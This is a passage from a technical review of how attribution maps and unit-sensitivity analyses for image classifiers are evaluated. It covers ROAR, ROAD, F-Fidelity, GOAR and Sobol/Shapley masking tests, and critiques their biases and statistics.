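The number $z$ determines the class $y$. The vector $\mathbf{a}$ is zero except in its first four entries, so only four of the 16 features depend on $z$. All 16 contain shared noise $\eta$, scaled by $\mathbf{d}$, plus a little noise $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ of their own. Hooker and colleagues fitted a least-squares model and removed features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as if the ranking were good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, had been removed.

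They count this as a success for ROAR, but the formula allows another reading. A least-squares model gives feature $i$ a weight proportional to

$$a_i-c\,d_i,\qquad c=\frac{\mathbf{a}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\lVert\mathbf{d}\rVert^2+0.01}$$

For the 12 uninformative features, $a_i$ is zero but the weight is $-c\,d_i$, which is almost never zero. The model uses these features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it from the four informative ones. Removing them therefore damages the original model, and the test without retraining correctly detects this. A retrained model can cancel the noise by comparing the four informative features with one another, so it no longer needs the other 12. Both tests are right, but ROAR measures what is informative in the data, while the test without retraining measures what this model uses.

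Brocki and Chung (2023) draw the same distinction in *Feature Perturbation Augmentation for Reliable Evaluation of Importance Estimators in Neural Networks*. They suspect it explains why the basic methods did worse than chance in ROAR but better than chance in several other tests, including their own.

Retraining is useful when the question is about the data. Sourget and colleagues trained new networks on chest X-rays with the lungs removed to find out whether a diagnosis was still possible from the rest of the image, which only retraining could show. But retraining is a poor way to check an attribution map of one particular network.

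ROAR also fails for models that ignore some of their inputs by design. Hooker and colleagues give the example of a simple rule that uses only one of two redundant features. They say the experimenter has to recompute the ranking for such models after each round of retraining.

### What the masks tell a retrained network

Retraining creates a second problem, because the network sees thousands of masks paired with labels and can learn what the masks reveal about the labels. A fixed network can use a mask's outline only if it happens to recognise the shape.

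Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, analysed this with mutual information, written $I$, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If $C$ is the class, $M$ the mask and $x'$ the masked image after filling, then

$$I(x';C)=I(C;x'\mid M)+I(C;M)-I(C;M\mid x')$$

The left-hand side limits how accurate a retrained network can be. The first term on the right is the information the remaining pixels give about the class once the mask is known, which is the quantity the test should measure. The second is the information the mask gives about the class by itself. The third is the information about the class that the mask would add beyond the filled image, and it offsets the second only if the fill hides the mask.

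Rong and colleagues illustrate this with a task in which the network must say whether an object is on the left or the right. Suppose both sides are equally likely and masking with a perfect map puts a grey patch exactly over the object. The remaining pixels then carry no information about the class, but the position of the patch reveals it. The three terms are 0, 1 and 0 bits, so a retrained network can be right every time, which makes the perfect map look useless. With an invisible fill, the terms are 0, 1 and 1 bits, so the total is zero and accuracy falls to chance, as it should.

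The leak is large in practice. Rong and colleagues trained a network on masks alone, without any pixel values, for CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten classes. With masks from a SmoothGrad version of Integrated Gradients, it reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. This may partly explain why SmoothGrad did so badly in ROAR. When Hooker and colleagues used the same combination to remove half of the pixels from Birdsnap photographs, accuracy was 66.65%, the same as on unaltered photographs.

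To hide the mask, Rong and colleagues fill each removed pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j}=\tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours})+\tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If some neighbours are also missing, their values become unknowns in further equations of the same form, and a computer solves all the equations together. The method, called noisy linear imputation, then adds a little random noise so that a network can't detect the exact averages. A small network trained to spot the filled pixels made almost no errors with a constant fill, but many more with this one.

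The new fill made the test more consistent. Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, first by removing the most relevant pixels first and then by removing the least relevant first. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with retraining and a constant fill, and 0.61 with the new fill. Among the four variants of Integrated Gradients, the SmoothGrad version had ranked worst in one removal order and best in the other. With the new fill, it ranked best in both.

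Retraining also made much less difference with the new fill. The correlation between rankings with and without retraining rose from 0.15 to 0.84 when the most relevant pixels were removed first, and from 0.09 to 0.94 when the least relevant were removed first. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped the retraining and called the resulting method ROAD ("remove and debias"). Testing one attribution method took 33.3 seconds with ROAD, compared with 3,903 seconds with ROAR.

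ROAD keeps the original network, so it also avoids the objection that the test measures a different network. The evidence for its rankings is less complete. Two removal orders can agree and both be wrong, and all eight methods tested were variants of Integrated Gradients or guided backpropagation. The fill also works best on scattered pixels, because their neighbours are still there to copy from.

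### Smoother maps score better

A retrained network can learn to restore scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, whatever values fill the gaps, but it can't restore a large missing block this way. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, compared two ways of removing the same share of each picture in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. One removed random pixels and the other a random rectangle, and neither used any information about a network.

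| Share removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after removing random pixels | 0.7556 | 0.7269 | 0.7099 | 0.6772 | 0.6195 |
| Accuracy after removing a random block | 0.6586 | 0.4384 | 0.2815 | 0.1705 | 0.0533 |

In ROAR, the random block would count as a far better explanation than the random pixels. Beating random pixels is therefore weak evidence for any map that marks compact regions. This applies to the best methods in Hooker and colleagues' comparison, because they seemed to remove whole objects while the others removed scattered pixels. Their best result on Birdsnap with 90% removed was 5.20%, close to the 5.33% for a random block on CUB-200. The match is only suggestive because the datasets and training set-ups differ, but a random block would have been a harder baseline to beat.

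Song and colleagues then asked if smoothing a map would improve its score. Let $Z$ stand for the network and attribution method that produced a map $A$, and let $\tilde A$ be the same map after processing that uses nothing but the map itself. The data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, gives

$$I(Z;\tilde A\mid X)\le I(Z;A\mid X)$$

for images $X$. In other words, smoothing can't add information about the network. They proved that the ROAR score can improve anyway, even when the processing destroys all of that information.

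Their proof uses an image of two pixels, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each 0 or 1 with equal probability. The label is simply $X_1$. The map is (2, 1) if the first pixel is supposed to be important and (1, 2) if the second is, and each case is equally likely. ROAR removes the higher-ranked pixel:

- With the map (2, 1), only $X_2$ remains. It says nothing about the label, so a retrained model is right 50% of the time.
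- With the map (1, 2), $X_1$ remains and a retrained model is right 100% of the time.

Suppose we replace the two values with their sum and their sum minus a small number $\varepsilon$. Both maps become $(3, 3-\varepsilon)$, so they no longer show which pixel was supposed to matter. ROAR then always removes $X_1$, which gives 50% accuracy, the best possible score. If the original model relied on $X_2$, ROAR would give the correct map the worst score and the uninformative map the best.

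This example shows that processing a map can improve its score, but not how often it does. The processing step favours the pixel that holds the label, and favouring the other one would have made the score worse. Song and colleagues therefore ran experiments on CIFAR-10, CUB-200 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers), with nine attribution and baseline maps and three removal levels, giving 81 comparisons between a map and its processed version. Slight Gaussian smoothing improved the ROAR score in 76 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Replacing each value with the largest one nearby improved them in 74 and 76, respectively. Only Grad-CAM gave inconclusive results, probably because its maps are already coarse.

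Among unprocessed maps, smoother ones also tended to score better. Song and colleagues measured each mask's total variation, which is low when neighbouring pixels are alike. Across methods, a linear fit to total variation explained 82% to 95% of the variance in ROAR accuracy, depending on the dataset and removal level.

The inequality doesn't prove that every such improvement is spurious. Reversing a map preserves all its information, yet it turns the best possible ranking into the worst. Smoothing can discard information and still improve the ranking, for instance by averaging out noise in the gradient. The comparison of random pixels with random blocks is stronger evidence of a bias, because neither ranking contains any information about which pixels matter. Song and colleagues want researchers to report total variation with ROAR and ROAD scores, and don't recommend abandoning either method.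 Another check is to smooth all the maps by the same amount and see if their order changes.

### Training once with random masks

Training can adapt a network to masks without using the maps under test. Brocki and Chung added randomly masked images to the network's ordinary training. For ImageNet, they altered half of the training batches by setting as many as 30% of the pixels to zero and occasionally enlarging a pixel into a square of up to 10 by 10. They then computed and tested the maps on this network without further training. Because the masks are random, their shapes contain no information about the class.

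The network's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 74.7% on ImageNet, from 83.5% to 81.5% on Food-101 and from 93.0% to 92.7% on CIFAR-10, but the masking test separated some maps from chance much more clearly. On Food-101, the area between the LeRF and MoRF curves for signed Integrated Gradients rose from 11.6 to 67.7, while the area for a random ranking stayed at zero. The area for SmoothGrad-Squared, which is unsigned, hardly changed (31.2 and 31.3).

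Much of the gain for signed maps came from pixels with negative values. These pixels are meant to be evidence against the class, so removing them first should raise the class score. The score did rise in the network trained with random masks, but it fell at once in the ordinary network. Brocki and Chung think damage from the masking had hidden the effect. However, the maps also came from a different network, so the new training may instead have changed the network in a way that lets gradient-based maps describe it better.

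Results from a network trained on masked images may not carry over to a network already in use. This doesn't matter if the mask-trained network is the one people will use, because the test and the map then concern the same network. Brocki and Chung also warn that training on random masks should protect only against random damage, so a map that finds adversarial pixels could still score well.

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, adapt a network that already exists. They copy it, train the copy further on images with up to 10% of the pixels masked at random, and use the copy only for testing. The test never removes more than the copy has learned to handle. If a map marks $s$ of an image's $N$ pixels, it removes a random selection of

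$$\min(0.5\,s,\;0.1\,N)$$

of them, and averages over 50 selections. In an image of 1,024 pixels with 512 marked, for example, it removes about 102 at a time instead of all 512.

To check the test, they took maps from a good method and replaced more and more of each map with noise. If the original map was good, the less noisy version should always rank higher, so the correct order is known in advance. The table gives the correlation between that order and the order each test produced when it removed marked pixels. A value of 1 is a perfect match and −1 is the exact reverse. CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet are collections of small photographs.

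| Map and dataset | Ordinary masking | ROAR | Random selection, original network | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad-Squared, CIFAR-100 | 0.68 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, CIFAR-100 | −0.81 | −0.99 | −0.20 | 0.60 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.69 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM, Tiny-ImageNet | 0.97 | −0.63 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On CIFAR-100, ROAR ranked the Grad-CAM maps in almost exactly reverse order. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to leakage from the masks and possible problems with convergence in training. A preference for smooth maps can't explain the result, because it would have favoured the undamaged maps.

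In three of the four rows, the random selection did as well on the original network as on the adapted copy. Most of the benefit therefore came from removing fewer pixels at a time, which needs no training. When the researchers removed *unmarked* pixels instead, all four tests, including ordinary masking, recovered the correct order perfectly. Both changes are worth trying before training anything.

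### Shifting the image instead of deleting pixels

Park, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)*, object to deleting pixels at all. If several pixels each suffice to tell two classes apart, a retrained network fails only once all of them are gone. Suppose two images differ by 1 in the first pixel and by 2 in the second. An attribution map with the values (1, 2) matches the difference and one with (2, 1) doesn't, but with either map, accuracy drops only after both pixels are deleted. The result also depends on the coordinate system used to represent the image. In a rotated system, the same difference could lie in a single coordinate, and one deletion would remove it.

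GOAR therefore treats the attributions as a direction, $v$, and subtracts it from the image, $x$, to get $x-v$. A network retrained on the shifted images could learn to recognise the pattern of $v$, much as it learns masks in ROAR. To prevent this, Park and colleagues add a little noise and use a diffusion model to turn the result back into a natural-looking image. They then retrain the network and count the images it has misclassified at any strength of shift so far. The count is cumulative because shifting the images too far can make the classes distinguishable again.

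In their first experiment, two classes differed equally in all 64 features, and the researchers added increasing noise to the true direction. GOAR detected the loss of quality, while ROAR and ROAD gave every version the same score. But all 64 features matter equally in these data, so no removal order is better than another, and a test of rankings has no difference to detect. On three sets of tabular data with known importances, GOAR's scores correlated positively with all six measures of accuracy, while ROAR's correlated negatively. These results are better evidence, though the diffusion step matters most for images, where the true importances were unknown.

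GOAR suits maps that give a direction of change for each pixel, but not maps like Grad-CAM, which only highlight regions. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad performed best on both images and tables. One might expect this, because the test moves each input along its attributions and the gradient is the direction in which the score changes fastest. Park and colleagues accept that deleting pixels is reasonable if the aim is to rank pixels, which is what most saliency maps are for.

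### When the extra training is worth its cost

Masking random pixels and measuring accuracy can quickly show whether a network needs adapting. When Zheng and colleagues did this, their CIFAR-100 network's accuracy fell from 73.23% to 56.70% with 5% of pixels masked and 41.81% with 10% masked, while the adapted copy stayed at about 73%. When accuracy drops this much, adapting a copy is worthwhile, and the same copy can be used for every map. When accuracy barely moves, masking without adaptation is enough. This was true of one of the two text classifiers they checked, which fell only from 82.45% to 79.82% with 10% masked, while the other fell from 80.85% to 73.28%.

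The copy should still resemble the original. Zheng and colleagues found that training with larger masks made the copy more robust but reduced its agreement with the original network's predictions. Even on clean images, their adapted vision transformer fell from 50.25% to 46.91%. An experimenter should therefore report how often the copy and the original agree, and keep the training masks as small as the test allows.

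It is also possible to estimate the damage done by masking without any training. *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* does this by applying masks made for other images. Let $F$ be the accuracy lost when the most relevant pixels go first and $U$ the loss when the least relevant go first, each measured as the area above the accuracy curve. $F^s$ and $U^s$ are the same losses with the borrowed masks. The part of $F$ that is due to artefacts is then at most

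$$\delta=U+F^s-U^s$$

This assumes that borrowed masks cause artefacts as strong as those from the image's own masks, and that they remove equally useful content in both orders. The second assumption is doubtful because objects tend to be near the centre of photographs, but the error would make $\delta$ too large, so $\delta$ would still be a safe limit. With up to 20% of the pixels blurred on ImageNet, SmoothGrad had a loss of 6.0 and a limit of 0.2, and the plain gradient had a loss of 3.8 and a limit of 0.4 (all values multiplied by 100). Artefacts were too small to reverse the order of the two methods, so retraining would have added little.

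Another option is to keep the model unchanged and regenerate its input. In *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector*, D'Amicantonio and Bondarev (2026) use a diffusion model to rebuild a video's features without chosen events, then measure how the scores of six unmodified detectors change. As a control, they delete the same number of random items. Removing the chain of events that led to an outcome changed all six scores far more than the control did, although both altered the features by about the same amount. When they also trained the generator to make the altered versions differ from the original, the score changes tracked how far the features had moved instead of what had been removed. A generator for such a test should therefore learn only to reconstruct.

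Of the named tests, ROAD needs the least compute to compare many maps of one fixed network, and its bias toward smooth maps is easy to check. Training with random masks from the start suits a developer who hasn't yet trained the final network and can accept losing a point or two of accuracy. ROAR is much harder to justify for comparing many maps, because comparing 18 methods on one dataset, at five levels with five runs each, requires training 450 networks. ROAR is practical when the question is about a single region, such as whether a disease can still be detected in X-rays with the lungs masked, because that needs only one mask per image and a handful of networks.

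## Masking activations to test which units are sensitive to what

Researchers can also apply a guided mask to activations inside the network to test whether certain units respond to an image property such as colour or sharpness. Kharyuk, Matveev and Oseledets (2025), in *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks*, ran such a test on the ImageNet classifiers AlexNet, VGG11 and ResNet18. They altered photographs in twelve ways and computed how much of each unit's variation came from each alteration. Then they disturbed the units with the highest values and checked whether the predictions changed as those values implied.

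### Sampling the image changes

The twelve changes form two sets. The first contains erasing a rectangle, sharpening by a fixed amount, rolling (shifting the picture so that whatever leaves one side reappears on the other), converting to grayscale, and applying Gaussian blur. The second contains changing the brightness, contrast, saturation or hue, flipping horizontally, rotating slightly, and blurring an elliptical region.

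The sampler varies all the changes in a set together, along with the class of the photograph, whether the photograph comes from the training or the validation images, and the order of the changes. Order matters because rotating a picture and then erasing a rectangle gives a different result from erasing first. In total, the first set has eight variables and the second has ten.

The analysis is possible because it uses so few variables. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, applied the same mathematical methods to a tiny network that processes diabetes records, but considered these methods inapplicable to image classifiers such as VGG-16 and ResNet-18. Even with eight variables, Kharyuk and colleagues needed about 2.4 million altered images to estimate one group of values for AlexNet.

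The results depend on how much each variable varies. Hue covers its whole range in these experiments, while rotation never exceeds 10 degrees. Larger rotations would account for more of a unit's variance and leave a smaller share for the other variables, so "this unit is sensitive to hue" means that it is more sensitive to hue than to the other changes over these ranges.

### Dividing a unit's variance

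Let $Y$ be a unit's activation and $X_1,\dots,X_d$ the variables. The first-order Sobol index is the share of the variance that one variable explains by itself:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\left(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_i]\right)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To compute it, fix $X_i$ at some value, average the activation over everything else, and see how much that average varies as $X_i$ changes. The total Sobol index also counts every interaction that involves the variable. It is the share of variance that remains, on average, once all the *other* variables are fixed:

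$$T_i=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\right]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all variables except $X_i$. The Shapley effect applies the Shapley value to variance. Write $v(u)=\mathrm{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_u])/\mathrm{Var}(Y)$ for the share that a group of variables $u$ explains together. The effect is what variable $i$ adds to such groups, averaged over all the orders in which the variables could join:

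$$\mathrm{Sh}_i=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{u\not\ni i}\binom{d-1}{|u|}^{-1}\big(v(u\cup\{i\})-v(u)\big)$$

Suppose a unit responds to fine coloured texture. Its activation is 12 for an unaltered photograph, 4 for a blurred one, and 0 for a grayscale one, blurred or not. If separate coin tosses decide whether to blur the photograph and whether to make it grayscale, the mean activation is 4 and the variance is 24.

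The average activation is 8 for colour images and 0 for grayscale images. Each average is 4 from the mean, so grayscale alone accounts for a variance of 16. The averages for sharp and blurred images are 6 and 2, so blur alone accounts for a variance of 4. The remaining 4 comes from an interaction, because blurring lowers the activation only if the image is in colour.

| | Grayscale | Blur | Sum |
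|---|---|---|---|
| First-order Sobol index | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| Total Sobol index | 0.83 | 0.33 | 1.17 |
| Shapley effect | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

The first-order indices leave out the interaction, and the total indices count it twice. The Shapley effects split it equally, as *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) describes for independent variables.

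*Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2017) explains that when variables are independent, the first-order and interaction indices add up to one, so each can be read as a proportion of the explained variance. When variables depend on one another, the variance no longer divides in a unique way and, according to *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), the indices can't be read this way. Shapley effects avoid this problem. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) says their main advantages are that they are never negative and always add up to one, even when variables are dependent.

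Kharyuk and colleagues computed the Sobol indices and Shapley effects from different images. For the Sobol indices, they applied the changes in a set one after another. For the Shapley effects, they added a switch that could leave out any change, because an image with too many alterations stops resembling a photograph. They prefer Shapley effects here partly because a switch and its settings are dependent, but they also merge each switch with its settings into one variable, which makes the variables independent again. The difference in images therefore matters more, since a unit can have a high Shapley effect and a low Sobol index for blur because the images used for the Shapley effects were less heavily altered.

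### A large share of a small variance

A sensitivity value is a proportion, so it doesn't measure how much a unit varies. Blur can account for 90% of the variation in a unit whose activation barely changes. Kharyuk and colleagues found no connection between the units most sensitive to a single change and the units with the highest variance, whether or not they scaled the variance by the mean activation. In one AlexNet channel, the positions more sensitive to grayscale varied less.

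The share belonging to the photograph's class generally grows with depth, as expected in a classifier, but some deep units remain sensitive to changes as simple as grayscale. The order of the changes has low first-order indices and high total indices, so it matters mainly in combination with other variables.

In the convolutional layers, the analysis assigns a value to every position of every channel, so for some changes the value may reflect a location in the image more than a specialised channel. For example, the erased rectangles are centred in the middle three fifths of the image's width and height. Positions near the middle therefore lose their content more often, and they could score high for erasing even in a channel with no special response to missing content. A mask based on these values would then partly hide the middle of the image.

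### The masking test

For each of the twelve changes and the three other variables, Kharyuk and colleagues turned the sensitivity values into masks for the convolutional layers. They left the fully connected layers alone. The main type of mask multiplies the most sensitive activations by a constant $\alpha$ and doesn't touch the rest:

$$a'=\begin{cases}\alpha a & \text{if its sensitivity value is in the top } 1-q\\ a & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

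They set $\alpha$ to 0 to switch the activations off, 0.5 to halve them, and 1.5 to amplify them. The cut-off $q$ ran from 0.5 (the top half of the values in a layer) to 0.9 (the top tenth). Combining the values of $\alpha$ and $q$ gives 15 masks. Two more masks multiply every activation, one by its sensitivity value and the other by one minus that value.

They measured top-1 accuracy under each mask, on unaltered photographs and on photographs with one change. For each combination of image change and masking variable, they computed the Spearman correlation between the two lists of accuracies. A correlation of 1 means the masks rank in the same order from least to most harmful on both sets of images.

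They predicted that the correlation would be lowest where the mask matches the image change. For example, masks built from grayscale sensitivity should disturb the order more for grayscale images than masks built from rotation sensitivity. These are the correlations for matching pairs with Shapley effects. Bold marks the cases where the matching mask alone had the lowest correlation of all the masks tried on those images.

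| Image change | AlexNet | VGG11 | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing | **0.821** | **0.858** | **0.978** |
| Sharpening | 0.988 | 0.998 | 0.995 |
| Rolling | **0.924** | 0.988 | 0.995 |
| Grayscale | **0.919** | **0.875** | 0.993 |
| Gaussian blur | **0.917** | 0.968 | **0.936** |
| Brightness | **0.936** | **0.929** | 0.980 |
| Contrast | 0.904 | 0.917 | **0.961** |
| Saturation | **0.816** | 0.880 | 0.993 |
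| Hue | **0.730** | **0.650** | **0.971** |
| Horizontal flip | 0.998 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Rotation | **0.953** | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| Elliptical blur | 0.990 | **0.995** | 1.000 |

The matching mask came lowest, as predicted, in 17 of the 36 cases. If the masks were interchangeable, this would happen about four times, so the sensitivity values contain some information about the changes. Hue and erasing were the only changes for which the matching mask was lowest in all three networks. First-order Sobol indices did as well as Shapley effects on AlexNet and better on VGG11, where they also identified rolling and Gaussian blur.

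Total Sobol indices mostly failed. For erased images, the matching mask had the highest correlation in both AlexNet (0.985) and VGG11 (0.983). Kharyuk and colleagues think this is because total indices include interactions. A unit that responds to blur only in combination with hue gets a high total index for both, so the masks for different changes select many of the same units.

Some other failures also come from overlap. On VGG11, images with altered saturation had a lower correlation under the hue masks (0.750) than under the saturation masks (0.880). Both changes affect colour, and units that respond to one are likely to respond to the other. Similarly, sharpened images on AlexNet had their lowest correlation under the Gaussian blur masks. This counts as a failure in the test, although blur and sharpening alter the same property of the image.

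The flip results are uninformative for a different reason. Flipping the photographs changed each network's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so the accuracies under the masks were unlikely to differ much either. A correlation near 1 would be expected whether or not the sensitivity values for flipping were right.

### Why ResNet18's correlations are close to one

All but two of ResNet18's matching correlations are above 0.97. Kharyuk and colleagues describe ResNet18 as the network most resistant to distortion in their tests, and acknowledge that top-1 accuracy, as an average, hides much of the detail.

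The length of the lists adds to the problem. For $n$ masks without ties, the Spearman correlation is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d$ is the difference between a mask's two ranks. With the 17 masks, swapping two neighbours in the order gives $\sum d^2=2$ and $\rho=0.998$. Almost all of the published correlations fall on the steps that this formula gives for $n=17$, so each one seems to rest on 17 pairs of accuracies for the whole network. ResNet18's value of 0.993 for grayscale is equivalent to three such swaps. Masks with nearly equal accuracies can change places through sampling error alone, so a gap between 0.993 and 0.998 is poor evidence of anything. The value of 0.650 for hue on VGG11 needs a far larger reordering.

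Most of the order was also predictable. Switching off half of the activations will usually do more harm than halving a tenth of them, whatever the images and whichever variable guided the mask. This pushes all the correlations towards 1, so a difference can show up only among masks of similar severity.

### From the correlations to the units

The test assumes, as Kharyuk and colleagues state, that if the sensitivity values are right, disturbing the matching units should make the accuracies on altered images deviate more from those on unaltered ones, and so lower the correlation. Neither step follows from the definition of a sensitivity value.

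The deviation could go the other way if some units carry most of a network's response to colour. Switching them off may make the network respond more similarly to a colour photograph and its grayscale copy. The two lists of accuracies would then be more similar, and correct sensitivity values would produce a higher correlation.

Rank correlation also doesn't measure how much each mask lowers accuracy. Suppose three masks lower accuracy on colour photographs from 56% to 50%, 40% and 20%, and on grayscale copies from 34% to 20%, 8% and 1%. The lightest mask lowers accuracy by 6 points on the colour images and 14 on the grayscale ones, which would be a striking difference. The correlation doesn't show it, because the masks rank in the same order on both sets of images and the correlation is therefore 1.

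If the predicted pattern is missing, either the sensitivity values or the prediction could be wrong. Wrong values are unlikely to produce the pattern, though, so its appearance for hue supports the hue values. But this evidence concerns a large group of units, at least a tenth of the values in a layer, and doesn't establish that any one of them is specialised. Studies that switch off units one at a time can test that.

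Kharyuk and colleagues derive all the masks they describe, including those in the appendices, from sensitivity values, and they don't report random masks of equal size. The mismatched masks partly make up for this. A hue mask and a rotation mask with the same cut-off alter the same share of activations, so comparisons within each row of the correlation matrix are reasonably fair. However, every mismatched mask also selects units that are sensitive to something, and these may be more active or more important than average. Only random masks could show how much of a correlation comes from disturbing that many units anywhere in the network.

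### The test on individual classes

The last layer has one unit per class, so its sensitivity values apply to class scores. For each change, Kharyuk and colleagues listed the five most sensitive classes. They then applied the change to the images, amplified the convolutional-layer activations most sensitive to it by a factor of 1.5, and recorded the network's top five predictions. They reasoned that if the lists were right, the predictions should shift towards the sensitive classes.

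They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, which divides the number of classes the two sets share by the number of different classes in both sets together. Two sets of five with $k$ classes in common have an index of $k/(10-k)$. For two random sets drawn from 1,000 classes, the expected value is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{5}\frac{k}{10-k}\cdot\frac{\binom{5}{k}\binom{995}{5-k}}{\binom{1000}{5}}\approx 0.0028$$

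Almost all of this comes from $k=1$, which has a probability of about 2.5% and an index of 1/9.

The best result was for erasing on AlexNet, where the five classes with the highest first-order Sobol indices were screen, television, monitor, lighter and pedestal. These are the mean overlaps for that case and for some others:

| Network and change | Top 50% | Top 40% | Top 30% | Top 20% | Top 10% |
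|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, erasing | 0.0672 | 0.0791 | 0.0883 | 0.1007 | 0.1373 |
| ResNet18, contrast | 0.0812 | 0.0834 | 0.0872 | 0.0888 | 0.0661 |
| ResNet18, hue | 0.0468 | 0.0397 | 0.0305 | 0.0310 | 0.0325 |
| ResNet18, saturation | 0.0058 | 0.0127 | 0.0188 | 0.0177 | 0.0176 |
| AlexNet, Gaussian blur | 0.0017 | 0.0020 | 0.0021 | 0.0021 | 0.0024 |
| VGG11, erasing | 0.0018 | 0.0012 | 0.0007 | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |

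The AlexNet overlap for erasing is 24 times chance with the top half of the activations amplified, and 49 times chance with the top tenth. The overlaps for contrast, hue and saturation on ResNet18 are also well above chance. The other 32 of the 36 cases, including all of those for VGG11, have overlaps of at most 0.0053 in the last column, close to what two random lists would give.

Even 49 times chance is weaker evidence than it seems, because a network's predictions on altered images are never a random draw from 1,000 classes. Kharyuk and colleagues point out that an erased rectangle looks rather like a blank screen. AlexNet may well predict "screen" or "television" for such images with all its activations intact. Similarly, ResNet-50 predicted "maze" and "crossword puzzle" for images with blacked-out patches in Jain and colleagues' experiments.

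The rise in overlap from 0.067 to 0.137 doesn't exclude this. The most sensitive activations may have the strongest link to those classes, but the mask also gets smaller from left to right. If the erased rectangle had already caused a tendency toward those classes and amplifying half of the activations hid it, the overlap would rise as the mask shrank, and might be highest with no mask at all. Measuring the overlap for the unmasked network on the same erased images would distinguish the two explanations, but the published comparison covers only masks from the top half to the top tenth of activations.

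A single common prediction could also account for much of the ResNet18 result. An average of 0.0888 requires one of the five listed classes to appear in the top five for about 80% of images, or two of them for about 36%. Jigsaw puzzle is the first class on the ResNet18 list for contrast. If the network often predicts that class when something disturbs it, the overlap will be high whichever units the experimenter amplifies.

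The lists are not very stable. The classes most sensitive to erasing in AlexNet, ranked by Shapley effect, are rock python, magnetic compass, paperknife, maraca and ladle, none of which is on the first-order list. Some Shapley effects also look too large. On VGG11, 48% of the variance in the score for "ram" supposedly comes from a fixed sharpening that lowers the network's accuracy only from 68.9% to 68.6%. The VGG11 estimates for that set of changes used about 490,000 samples, compared with 3.9 million for AlexNet, and the highest of 1,000 noisy estimates will tend to be too high.

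Kharyuk and colleagues support many of the lists by describing what the classes look like, and conclude that even classes that the masking test doesn't support seem correct. Some of these descriptions undermine the claim they are meant to support. For example, the tree frog class is on the grayscale list for all three networks, and Kharyuk and colleagues explain that its images are mainly green, so the network seems not to rely on colour. But if it didn't rely on colour, converting the image to grayscale should hardly affect the score. The masking test was supposed to replace judgements about whether a class looks plausible.

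An overlap near chance doesn't refute a list either. If a class score is highly sensitive to erasing, amplifying the sensitive units may lower it, which would remove the class from the top five. Kharyuk and colleagues recognise this and suggest looking for classes that the masks systematically suppress.

### A stronger version

The simplest improvement would be to replace the rank correlation with a difference in damage. Let $s(m,c)$ be the average logit of the true class under mask $m$ and image change $c$, with 0 for no mask or no change. The extra damage that the mask does to altered images is

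$$\Delta(m,c)=\big[s(0,c)-s(m,c)\big]-\big[s(0,0)-s(m,0)\big]$$

The experimenter would compare $\Delta$ for the matching mask with $\Delta$ for mismatched masks and many random masks. The random masks should contain the same number of units from the same layer, with similar average activations, because disturbing very active units may do more damage regardless of what they respond to. Masking one layer at a time would show where the effect arises, and masking whole channels would separate the effect of a channel's specialisation from the effect of position in the image. For overlapping changes such as hue and saturation, the experimenter could select the units whose values differ most between the two.

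Part of this needs no new experiments, because Kharyuk and colleagues have published their masked networks' top five predictions and the corresponding outputs, along with the sensitivity values and code. One could use these to check how often ResNet18 predicts "jigsaw puzzle" under masks for changes other than contrast. Testing random masks would require running the networks again.

The direction of the effect would still be uncertain, because $\Delta$ could be positive or negative for units that respond to the change. A more direct test of the claim would run the network on a grayscale photograph while giving the selected units the activations they had for the colour original. If those units carry the response to grayscale, the class scores should move back towards their values for the colour photograph, and further than when the experimenter restores the same number of random units. If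 the scores hardly move, the units may still respond to the loss of colour, but the later layers make little use of that response.

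## Removing units to test whether they matter to the prediction

Suppose a unit in a scene classifier is most active where a photograph shows snow. It is tempting to conclude that the classifier uses this unit to recognise ski resorts by their snow, but that conclusion combines three claims:

- The unit responds to snow.
- The network needs the unit, so its predictions get worse without it.
- The unit carries information about snow to the output, which is why the predictions get worse.

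Comparing the unit's activity on different images can test the first claim, and ablation (switching the unit off) can test the second. The third can be false even if the other two are true. For example, the unit might also respond to bright sky, and the later layers might use it only for that. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes between the information a network represents, the parts that affect its behaviour, and the role those parts play.

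### What a unit responds to

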